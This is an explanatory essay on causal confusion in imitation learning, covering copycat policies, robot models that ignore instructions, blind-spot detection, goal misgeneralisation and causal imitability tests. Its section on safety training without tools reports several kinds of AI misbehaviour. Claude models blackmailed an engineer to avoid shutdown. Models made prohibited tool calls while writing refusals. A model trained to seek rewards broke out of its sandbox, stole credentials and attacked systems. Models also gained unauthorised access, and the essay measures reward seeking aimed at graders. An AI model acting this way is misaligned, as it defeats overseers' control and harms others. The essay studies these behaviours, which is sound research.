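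Their remedy adds a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the current action. Otherwise, the policy would have to remove all information about the previous action from its representation, including what it needs to predict the current one. The problem has persisted in driving, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes other remedies, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

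*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs neither rewards nor expert queries. The developer randomises the starting conditions, and the expert gives demonstrations from them. The method keeps an input if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. Otherwise it masks the input. In the corridor, the engineer would wet the floor before randomly chosen runs. The wetness reading at the start and the operator's speed both depend on the floor, so the method keeps the reading. Nobody has driven yet, so the lamp is off at the start whether or not the floor is wet, and the method masks it.

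Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never masks a true cause if certain assumptions hold. These include that the expert's way of responding stays the same over time and that the expert ignores inputs that do not reflect the underlying state. The proof does not guarantee that the method masks every nuisance variable. They demonstrate the method on two simple control systems.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They trained the policy's image-processing layers to respond most strongly in the same places. In the driving tests, their method's improvement over plain cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's. The researchers assume that experts don't look at irrelevant things, but acknowledge that they sometimes do.

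### Robot models that ignore their instructions

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. If each task in those demonstrations has its own camera angle or background, the model can tell from the image which task to do, and the instruction becomes redundant.

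*APT* (2026) shows how little a model loses in training by ignoring the instruction. Let H(ℓ | v) be the entropy of the instruction ℓ given the image v, a measure of how uncertain the instruction remains once someone has seen the image. If this is at most ε, then

L(with instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(with instruction) + ε,

where L is the lowest loss that a policy with those inputs can achieve. Suppose there are two equally common tasks and the camera angle correctly indicates the task in 99% of demonstrations. Then ε is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the angle revealed nothing. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to read the instruction.

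In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on instructions in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The model π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with instructions and 51.7% without them. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 69.1% of the time without instructions. When given new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the object used in the old task raised the average success rate on the new instructions from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the models had been failing at the new task partly because that object was present.

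These models had never practised the new tasks in those scenes, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill. A crossed-cue test reduces this problem by using only tasks and cues that the model knows. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on task A with cue A and task B with cue B, then tested them with the cues swapped. They recorded how often the model completed the instructed task. They also recorded the shortcut rate, the percentage of crossed trials in which the model attempted the task that matched the cue. In their main experiment, the tasks were picking up bowls from different places, and the cue was the camera's viewpoint.

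They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an extra classifier learns to identify the task from the model's visual features, while the part of the model that produces those features learns to make this difficult. This keeps the features shifting, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the features are. The table gives averages over three training runs for the largest difference in viewpoint.

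| Model | Success on crossed trials, before and after scrubbing | Shortcut rate, before and after | Success on familiar pairings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% | 70%, 69% |
| π0.5 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 74% |

Measuring the shortcut rate separately from the success rate is useful because a model can fail without taking the shortcut. Before scrubbing, SmolVLA failed 90% of crossed trials but never attempted the wrong task. Its success rate alone would have made it look almost as dependent on the viewpoint as π0. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's pretrained component with an older version, the shortcut rate rose to 45% on the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a model takes the shortcut.

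The averages for π0.5 combine two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the shortcut rate was still about 90%. The cue also remains in the model after scrubbing. After training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, even in models that no longer acted on the cue. A developer who looked only for traces of the cue inside such a model would therefore wrongly conclude that the model still acted on it. Penalising attention to the image was less effective and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

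Gerigk and colleagues used a physical two-armed robot and paired each task with a cup colour and a background. In trials where the cue belonged to a different task, the SmolVLA variant with the older component always followed the cue before scrubbing and never did afterwards, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Each condition had one training run, and each combination of task and cue had 20 trials.

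In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to separate what stays the same from what changes when the same movements are shown under altered viewpoints, backgrounds, cameras and image quality. The robot's policy then learns to predict the unchanging part of what comes next. In a simulated test with swapped viewpoints, this cut the share of trials in which the robot did the wrong task from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised the success rate from 0 to 0.58. On a real robot, wrong-task trials fell from 47.2% to zero.

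Both remedies depend on knowing something about the cue. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its results on crossed trials, which a developer can't do for a cue that nobody has noticed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only visual factors, and not, for example, biases in object layout or instruction wording. They add that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so removing it everywhere could do harm. The shortcut rates near 100% come from training sets of two tasks in which the cue matched the task every time. They show that a model will rely on a cue when the data permit it, but are little evidence of how often large, varied datasets permit it.

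A model that responds to its instruction may still be using a shortcut. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which GR00T-N1.6 had learned to reach for a red object in the lower of two positions. When the objects swapped places, the model grasped the correct one only 5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It had apparently learned to move down in response to the word "red". *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a similar effect in π0.5, where replacing the internal representation of the instruction with that of another task's instruction sends the arm to the other task's object. A tester therefore has to move the object as well as change the words to find out whether the model has located it.

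### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures de Haan and colleagues describe are really a matter of covariate shift rather than causation. Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs between training and use. A driving policy's actions affect its next inputs, so if it brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it just braked, which leads it to brake again.

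Spencer and colleagues start from the causal diagram. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but the clone can observe both. Confounding exists only if P(action | do(state)) differs from P(action | state), and Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in the experiments. A clone that sees everything the expert acts on will recover the expert's policy, given a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data that cover every situation. In the brake-light example, the demonstrations would include many moments when the light was on but the road had just cleared and the driver released the brake. From enough of these, a clone could learn that the light does not matter.

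They support this with experiments in which plain cloning from 25 demonstrations did about as well as the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, cloning scored 4,605 and the expert scored 4,487. They also report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different kinds of model. However, they regard these benchmarks as too easy to show the errors that accumulate in real driving, so the results are weak evidence about the driving data from Wang and co-workers.

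The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. Let ε be the clone's error rate and T the number of steps, and count one unit of cost for each step on which the clone departs from the expert. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If the model can represent the expert's policy, enough demonstrations will drive ε to zero.
- If it cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the clone will reach, the extra cost of cloning is at most TCε, where C is the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit a state. A simulator can reveal which states the clone visits, and reweighting the demonstrations to match reduces the bound to Tε.
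- If the clone reaches states that the expert never visits, the cost can grow as T²ε, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, and the developer has to go back to the expert.

With the 1% error rate and 100 steps used earlier, and C = 5, Tε is 1, TCε is 5, and T²ε is 100.

The objection seems right about the planted-action experiments, in which the clone had all the information it needed. Shao and colleagues agree that these settings contain no explicit hidden confounder, although they note that the nuisance correlation can be modeled as if there were one. But requiring the data to cover every situation is demanding. The training sets for crossed-cue tests contain no crossed examples, so the model could not learn whether to follow the viewpoint or the instruction from more demonstrations of the same kind, however many were added.

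Spencer and colleagues also concede that if a confounder is unobserved, a clone will do badly even with unlimited data. Swamy shows that an unobserved confounder can produce the same symptom. In one experiment, a learner repeatedly chose among five options, only one of which was correct. The expert it learned from knew which one, but the learner got only noisy feedback after each choice. Under some settings, a learner trained only on demonstrations picked an option at random and kept choosing it for 2,000 steps, so on average it was right a fifth of the time. A learner that had practised in the environment matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

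As in Swamy's control tasks, the learner trained only on demonstrations treats its own past actions as the expert's. For a hidden context c, states s and actions a, the two calculations are

- from demonstrations only: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) × p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)
- with practice: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The calculation leaves out a factor for the starting state. The extra term π_E is the probability that the expert would have taken the action, and it belongs in the calculation only if the expert did take it.

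Suppose the corridor operators choose a speed separately for each metre, driving fast 90% of the time on a dry floor and 10% on a wet one. The log omits wetness but records slips, which happen on 60% of wet metres and 10% of dry ones at either speed. The clone drives fast for two metres and slips on both. As before, the two slips alone put the probability of a wet floor at 90%. But the clone treats its own fast driving as an operator's, and an operator would rarely drive fast on a wet floor, so it acts as if the probability were only 10%. Each additional metre of fast driving multiplies the odds of a dry floor by 9, and a slip divides them by only 6, so as long as the clone keeps driving fast, it acts as if a dry floor were increasingly likely, even if it slips on every metre.

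A policy that repeats itself may therefore have had too few demonstrations, or it may lack a variable that the expert could see. More demonstrations that break up the repetition should help in the first case. In the second, they help the policy model the expert's behavior more accurately but don't stop it from mistaking its own actions for the expert's.

### What reliance on an input proves

If changing an input changes the action while everything else stays the same, the policy relies on that input. This conclusion needs no assumptions about hidden variables, so it is firmer than any conclusion from a test on logged data. The reliance isn't necessarily a mistake, because the input may be a proxy for something missing from the policy's inputs.

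Suppose the corridor log omits wetness but records whether the umbrella stand by the door is full, which it is on 90% of wet runs and 10% of dry ones. A clone trained on this log drives fast on 35% of runs when the stand is full and 88% when it is empty. The umbrella input helps the clone, which succeeds on 84.3% of runs, compared with 78.5% for a clone without it. Masking the input would therefore make the robot worse, though an engineer who fills the stand on a dry day and sees the robot slow down may conclude that it has learned something absurd. Adding a floor sensor would be a better repair, but the test doesn't show that wetness is the missing feature.

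The same ambiguity arises with real models. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes robots that learned to pack a burger and then fries, always starting with two burgers on the table. When a trial began with one burger, they skipped it and went to the fries. An input test would show that the robots rely on the number of burgers, but they needed to know which steps they had completed. In training, the number of burgers was a good substitute for that. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, an imitator in a simulated maze likewise comes to depend on a compass because of a wind it cannot observe.

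Finding no reliance is less informative, because the result applies only to the inputs and values that the developer tried. The original corridor clone has no inputs to change, so it would pass any test of this kind, even though it drives fast on 74% of wet floors.

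## Features that were absent or constant throughout training

Suppose the corridor robot has a floor sensor but trains in the always-dry simulator. It could learn to drive fast whatever the sensor reads, or to drive fast unless the sensor reads "wet". The two policies behave identically in every simulated run. In the real corridor, the policy that ignores the sensor succeeds 78% of the time, and the policy that uses it succeeds 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of the time.

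If a model multiplies the sensor reading by a weight and the reading is always zero in simulation, the simulated runs also cannot determine that weight, because every value gives the same predictions. The final weight then depends on its starting value and any penalty for large weights, not on the effect of wet floors. The engineer can still reveal the problem by feeding the policy a "wet" reading by hand, unless the robot has no floor sensor.

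### Asking an expert where the policy fails

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A car trained there keeps going when an ambulance approaches, because its inputs are the same with an ambulance as without one. Retraining the car on those inputs would not help, since the two situations need different actions. The paper's method leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate model to predict where the policy will fail, so that the car can request help there.

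Each state in the simulator, s_sim, corresponds to many real states, some with an ambulance and some without. An expert who can see the real state judges actions. Let A(s, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in real state s and 0 if it is acceptable, and let π_sim be the policy from the simulator. In this notation, a simulator state is a blind spot if

A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one real state s_real that maps to s_sim.

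One bad case is enough to make a state unsafe, so it is hard to establish that a state is safe. If an expert watches the corridor robot drive fast on ten runs and approves each time, the floor may have been dry on all ten. If 20% of runs are wet, all ten will be dry 11% of the time. If only 1% are wet, this rises to 90%, and the expert would have to watch about 300 runs to bring it below 5%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this problem state representation noise.

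Demonstrations add another kind of error, called action mismatch noise. An expert who performs the task doesn't judge the agent's action, so the agent can only compare its own choice with the expert's. The two may differ even when both are acceptable, for instance when two routes around an obstacle are equally good, and the agent then gets a false warning about a safe state.

The method turns these unreliable labels into a rule for requesting help:

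1. Combine the labels for each state by expectation maximisation, using an algorithm of Dawid and Skene. It starts from the average label in each state and uses these provisional answers to estimate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state produces each label. It then revises the answers using those estimates, and repeats until they stop changing.
2. Train a random forest to predict blind spots in states that the expert never labelled, giving more weight to states with confident answers. Blind spots are rare, so the forest could score well by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are the same size.
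3. Calibrate the forest, because the repetition makes blind spots seem more common than they are. The researchers hold back 30% of the data and choose the cutoff probability at which the share of held-back states that the forest flags matches the share of blind spots in the training data.
4. In use, let the agent follow its own policy, but ask the expert for an action whenever the predicted probability exceeds the cutoff.

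Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots, and that 20% of labels are "unacceptable" in a blind spot and 5% in a safe state. A state with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten has a 68% probability of being a blind spot, and one with two out of ten has a 31% probability. A majority vote would classify both states as safe. When the expert judges the agent's actions directly, safe states receive no false warnings, so the researchers fix that error rate at zero, and a single "unacceptable" label is enough to identify a blind spot.

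### What demonstrations leave out

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, each with an altered version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit. The altered game adds bad fruit, which the paddle should avoid, but the agent's inputs do not include the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes and earns a small bonus for flying high. In the altered game, the bird loses 100 points for flying high near copper pipes, but the agent cannot observe what a pipe is made of.

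The expert was a policy trained on the altered game. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to actions that were much worse. For Catcher, the table shows F1 scores on states the expert had not labelled. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. For FlappyBird, the table shows the agent's reward and how often the agent asked for help, both with the lenient expert.

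| Feedback | Catcher F1, strict expert | Catcher F1, lenient expert | FlappyBird reward | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Comparisons with the expert's action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 | – | – |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, after which the expert reviews each mismatch | 0.453 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
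| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.461 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| None; the agent never asks | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| None; the agent always asks | – | – | 13 | 100% |

The scores for random states show that the method can recover blind spots almost perfectly when the labels cover the states evenly and the expert is strict. Expectation maximisation did much better than a majority vote or training on the raw labels with comparisons in random states, but no better than the majority vote with demonstrations from a lenient expert. However, people do not normally give feedback on randomly chosen states, and the method scored far lower with all the realistic kinds of feedback.

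The main problem with demonstrations is that they contain almost no states close to bad fruit, where the agent will be, because a skilled player moves away from it at once. With corrections, the agent plays and the expert interrupts, so the labels come from states that the agent reaches. With the lenient FlappyBird expert, corrections closed 58% of the gap in reward between never asking and always asking, with requests on only 14% of occasions.

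Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate, but the FlappyBird agent then performed worse than one that never asked for help. The expert had flown low near copper pipes from the start, and the review found that flying differently in those early states was acceptable. The agent therefore stopped asking for help there, flew high, and reached dangerous states for which it had no labels. Without the review, false warnings in those early states made the agent ask for help, and the expert's answers kept it out of danger.

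Correcting an agent is riskier outside a video game, because the agent has to act in the real environment and someone has to notice an unacceptable action in time to stop it. The simulated expert never missed one, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well a tired or distracted supervisor would do.

### When nothing visible goes with the danger

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, an ambulance may be larger than most vehicles or have an unusual colour, even if the car has no input that identifies ambulances. Both test games satisfy this assumption by design. In one, bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side of the screen, and the agent observes the fruit's position. In the other, the dangerous copper pipes are close to the ground, and the agent observes their height. The games therefore test the method only when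 the assumption holds, and the results don't measure how often it holds elsewhere.

In the corridor example, asking for help improves the robot's success rate much more when the umbrella stand predicts whether a run is wet. Suppose the robot always drives fast, has no floor sensor, and can see the stand, which is full on 90% of wet runs and 10% of dry ones. If it asks a person to choose the speed whenever the stand is full, it asks on 26% of runs and succeeds on 90.6% of all runs, compared with 92% if it always asks and 78% if it never does. If the stand were unrelated to the weather but still full on 26% of runs, the robot would succeed on only 81.6%.

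The formal definition doesn't capture this difference. A few wet runs occur when the stand is empty, so both "full" and "empty" are blind spots, and a robot that followed the definition exactly would ask every time. To reduce requests, a developer has to consider how often the danger occurs in each state and how serious a mistake would be. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the cutoff can be adjusted for these factors, but in their experiments they weighted missed blind spots and unnecessary requests equally.

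### The coin at the end of the level

A feature can also be visible and still have no influence on what an agent learns. In CoinRun, a video game with thousands of automatically generated levels, a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and monsters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since agents earned points only for the coin. But "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of skill, because the agent could still avoid obstacles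 in the new levels but used that ability to reach the wrong place.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and failed in 40.87%. A program that chose at random between moving right, right and up, or right and down got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's success rate is therefore not good evidence that it had partly learned to seek coins. Its advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

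A developer who knows which correlation to break can often fix the problem with a small change to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. By Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in less than 1% of all those training levels, so even a small loss of reward was enough to change what the agent learned. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

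That amount of variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training data shows that this choice was wrong, because the target's colour and shape never varied separately.

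Changing one feature also leaves several explanations open. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to seek the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and adding a coin did not noticeably change them. A developer who had inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was seeking the wall.

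Armstrong and colleagues mostly tested a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. They let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins but no reward. The method then produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it trained on the average of the two rewards without a human choice. Much more of the information came from the unlabelled levels, where the coin and the end of the level were in different places, than from the person's choice. A developer has such levels only if the deployed environment is available and safe to explore.

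### Reading a reward as evidence about the training world

Designers can randomise a feature such as the coin only if they think of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to prepare an agent for features that its designer forgot. In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly along dirt paths and stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets, and checks that it produces good behaviour in a training world made of those three. The robot then encounters lava. If the reward doesn't penalise lava, a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight through the lava.

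Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and only for the world in which the designer tested it. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of dirt and grass squares. If w is a candidate for the true weights, w̃ the weights that the designer wrote and M̃ the training world, then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

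Here φ̃ is the average of the features along the paths a robot would take in the training world if it maximised the written reward. P(w) is the probability of the candidate before anyone sees the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more likely if it scores the behaviour produced by the written reward highly compared with the behaviour those other rewards would have produced.

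The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, seeing the written reward doesn't change its distribution. The calculation narrows down the weights on dirt and grass, but the weight on lava could still be anything from a large penalty to a large bonus.

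The robot draws a sample of candidate reward weights and plans for the worst of them at each step. Suppose it draws three candidates, which all give −1 for a square of dirt but give −10, −1 and +5 for a square of lava. A direct route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses nine of dirt. In the worst case, the direct route scores −23 and the detour −9, so the robot takes the detour. If it planned for the average candidate, the direct route would score −7, and the robot would cross the lava despite having computed the spread of possible rewards.

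A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by measuring each reward relative to the average features in the training world. This makes the planner prefer routes like those the designer had tested.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on grid maps in which lava covered 5% of the test world and none of the training world. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when lava produced the same reading as a target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the written reward gave no reason to favor either one, and the robot went to targets on which both agreed.

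In a harder version, the robot had no input labelled "lava", only 50 numbers per square whose distribution depended on the terrain. The method still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the planner considered it. A developer who wants this kind of protection should keep the raw observations available and avoid forcing each one into a known category.

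The drawback is that the robot avoids anything new, including things its designer would have welcomed, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In a warehouse that changes its flooring every month, such a robot might take long detours around harmless carpet. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar terrain, which would resemble the requests for help in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method. But the two methods suit different cases. Inverse reward design works only if the unfamiliar thing produces unfamiliar observations, so it could help with lava but not with a wet floor that looks dry to the robot.

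The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which was feasible on small grids. It assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. The written rewards in the experiments were chosen at random or by a fixed recipe, so the results do not show how well the formula describes the errors real designers make.

### Safety training without tools

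Recent language models provide an example outside games. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and increasingly deploy the same models as agents that use tools, for example to send emails or run commands. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the environments meant to make them harmless were chats without tools. The models largely behaved well in chats, but in fictional scenarios where they had tools and a goal, they sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

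Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was the gap in coverage. In one experiment, they kept the users' messages from the chat environments and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task. Models trained on a mixture that included these environments improved faster, by a small but significant margin, on tests that tempted them to misbehave. The experiment changed the tools and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

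Other results suggest that safety training doesn't always need to contain tools. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats worked just as well. In these, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice, with no tools and no temptation for the model itself. The training data therefore don't determine how a model will behave when it meets a feature missing from training, but the behaviour won't necessarily be bad, because what the model learned from other cases may carry over.

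Adding the missing scenario to training can also leave misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on imitations of the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the broader methods. Once a developer has trained on a test scenario, a good result there is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in untested situations.

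Tests have to record what an agent does as well as what it writes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that wrote refusals while making prohibited tool calls. A test that scored only the text would count some of these failures as successes. The paper distinguishes between unsafe advice, attempts that the system blocks, and actions that take effect.

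A feature that stays constant across tests can hide a problem, just as one that stays constant in training can. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in these exercises. Yet it appeared well behaved in evaluations with no obvious grader, so a test set made up only of such evaluations would have missed the problem.

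Real incidents have exposed similar gaps. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Before release, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness and found no single cause in training. The missing test therefore explains why nobody saw the problem in advance, but not why it existed. Testing every combination of conditions is not feasible, since even 20 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a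 million combinations.

A developer can still vary a suspected feature on purpose, as with the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) varied a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. In training, satisfying the grader usually coincides with doing what the developer wants, so good behaviour does not show which of the two the model has learned to pursue. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward one style of code and the developer prefers another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. If the copy trained to believe that graders favour the first style uses it in 70% of its programs, and the copy trained to believe that the developer favours it uses it in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points.

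The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet received safety training. For the later versions, honesty in two tests also depended strongly on what the documents said about the grader. To check the method, the researchers measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research trained it to exploit flaws in grading. Its average gap on one coding preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

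## Deciding whether the missing variable can be corrected for

A developer who has found signs of a missing variable may be able to correct for it without recording it, depending on how the variable connects to the expert's actions and to the reward. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an example in which correction is impossible, which amounts to a hidden coin flip. An expert sees the coin, picks the matching one of two actions and always earns a reward of 1. The log records the actions, half of them heads and half tails, but not the coin. A policy that copies these frequencies exactly but cannot see the coin matches it only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. Every other policy that cannot see the coin earns the same average, because picking heads with any probability p earns 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

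### When an expert is imitable

Zhang and his co-authors call an expert's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy π for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every environment that fits the causal diagram. Here y is the reward, P(y) is its distribution when the expert acts, and P(y | do(π)) is its distribution when the policy acts instead. The log doesn't have to contain the reward.

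The test uses only the diagram, where X is the action and Y is the reward. It first deletes the arrows that leave X, so any remaining connection between X and Y comes from something that influenced both. The expert is imitable if and only if some set Z of the policy's inputs blocks all these connections (Y ⊥ X | Z in the altered diagram). The right policy is then P(x | z), an ordinary clone that receives only the inputs in Z.

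The original corridor fails this test, but a small change makes it pass. After deleting the arrow from speed to success, the two diagrams are:

- **Fails:** speed ← wetness → success
- **Passes:** speed ← warning light ← wetness → success

In the second corridor, the operators cannot see the floor and rely on a recorded warning light. Suppose the light is off on 90% of dry runs and 10% of wet ones, and they drive fast exactly when it is off. Their speeds and outcomes are the same as in the original corridor, and they succeed on 89.4% of runs. A clone that sees the light also succeeds on 89.4%, even though nobody recorded wetness. Accounting for the umbrella stand from earlier removes only part of the connection, because those operators looked at the floor and not at the stand, and the clone that used the stand succeeded on only 84.3% of runs.

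A hidden variable is also harmless if it affects the action but has no separate effect on the reward. If operators sometimes drive slowly because they are in a cautious mood, a clone can reproduce how often they do so without data on their mood.

Failing the test means that in at least one environment with that diagram, the data do not lead to a policy that matches the expert. The actual numbers in a log can still rescue a particular case. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate step W, while a hidden variable affects both action and reward. The diagram fails, but the effect of each action follows from

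P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′).

This formula combines the effect of the action on W with the effect of W on the reward, and it calculates the second effect using the expert's usual mix of actions x′. With the probabilities in the example, always taking action 0 earns the reward 82% of the time, exactly as often as the expert does.

Knowing the effect of each action is not enough to match an expert, however. An engineer who learned the true success rates in the original corridor, 78% for fast and 80% for slow, would know to drive slowly but could not reach 89.4% without information about the floor. A developer therefore has to decide whether to aim to match the expert or to find the best policy the available inputs allow.

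### Several decisions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2021), extend the test to a series of actions X₁ to Xₙ. The developer chooses a set of inputs Zᵢ for each action from what is available before it. Working backwards from the last action, the developer redraws the diagram so that every later action depends on the imitator's inputs instead of the expert's. Each action Xᵢ must then meet one of two conditions:

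- Zᵢ blocks every connection between Xᵢ and Y that remains after deleting the arrows out of Xᵢ.
- Xᵢ no longer affects Y at all, because the later actions cancel its influence.

The second condition allows for unavoidable mistakes. For example, a robot might approach a puddle at the wrong speed but do no harm if it uses a sensor reading to reset its speed before it gets there.

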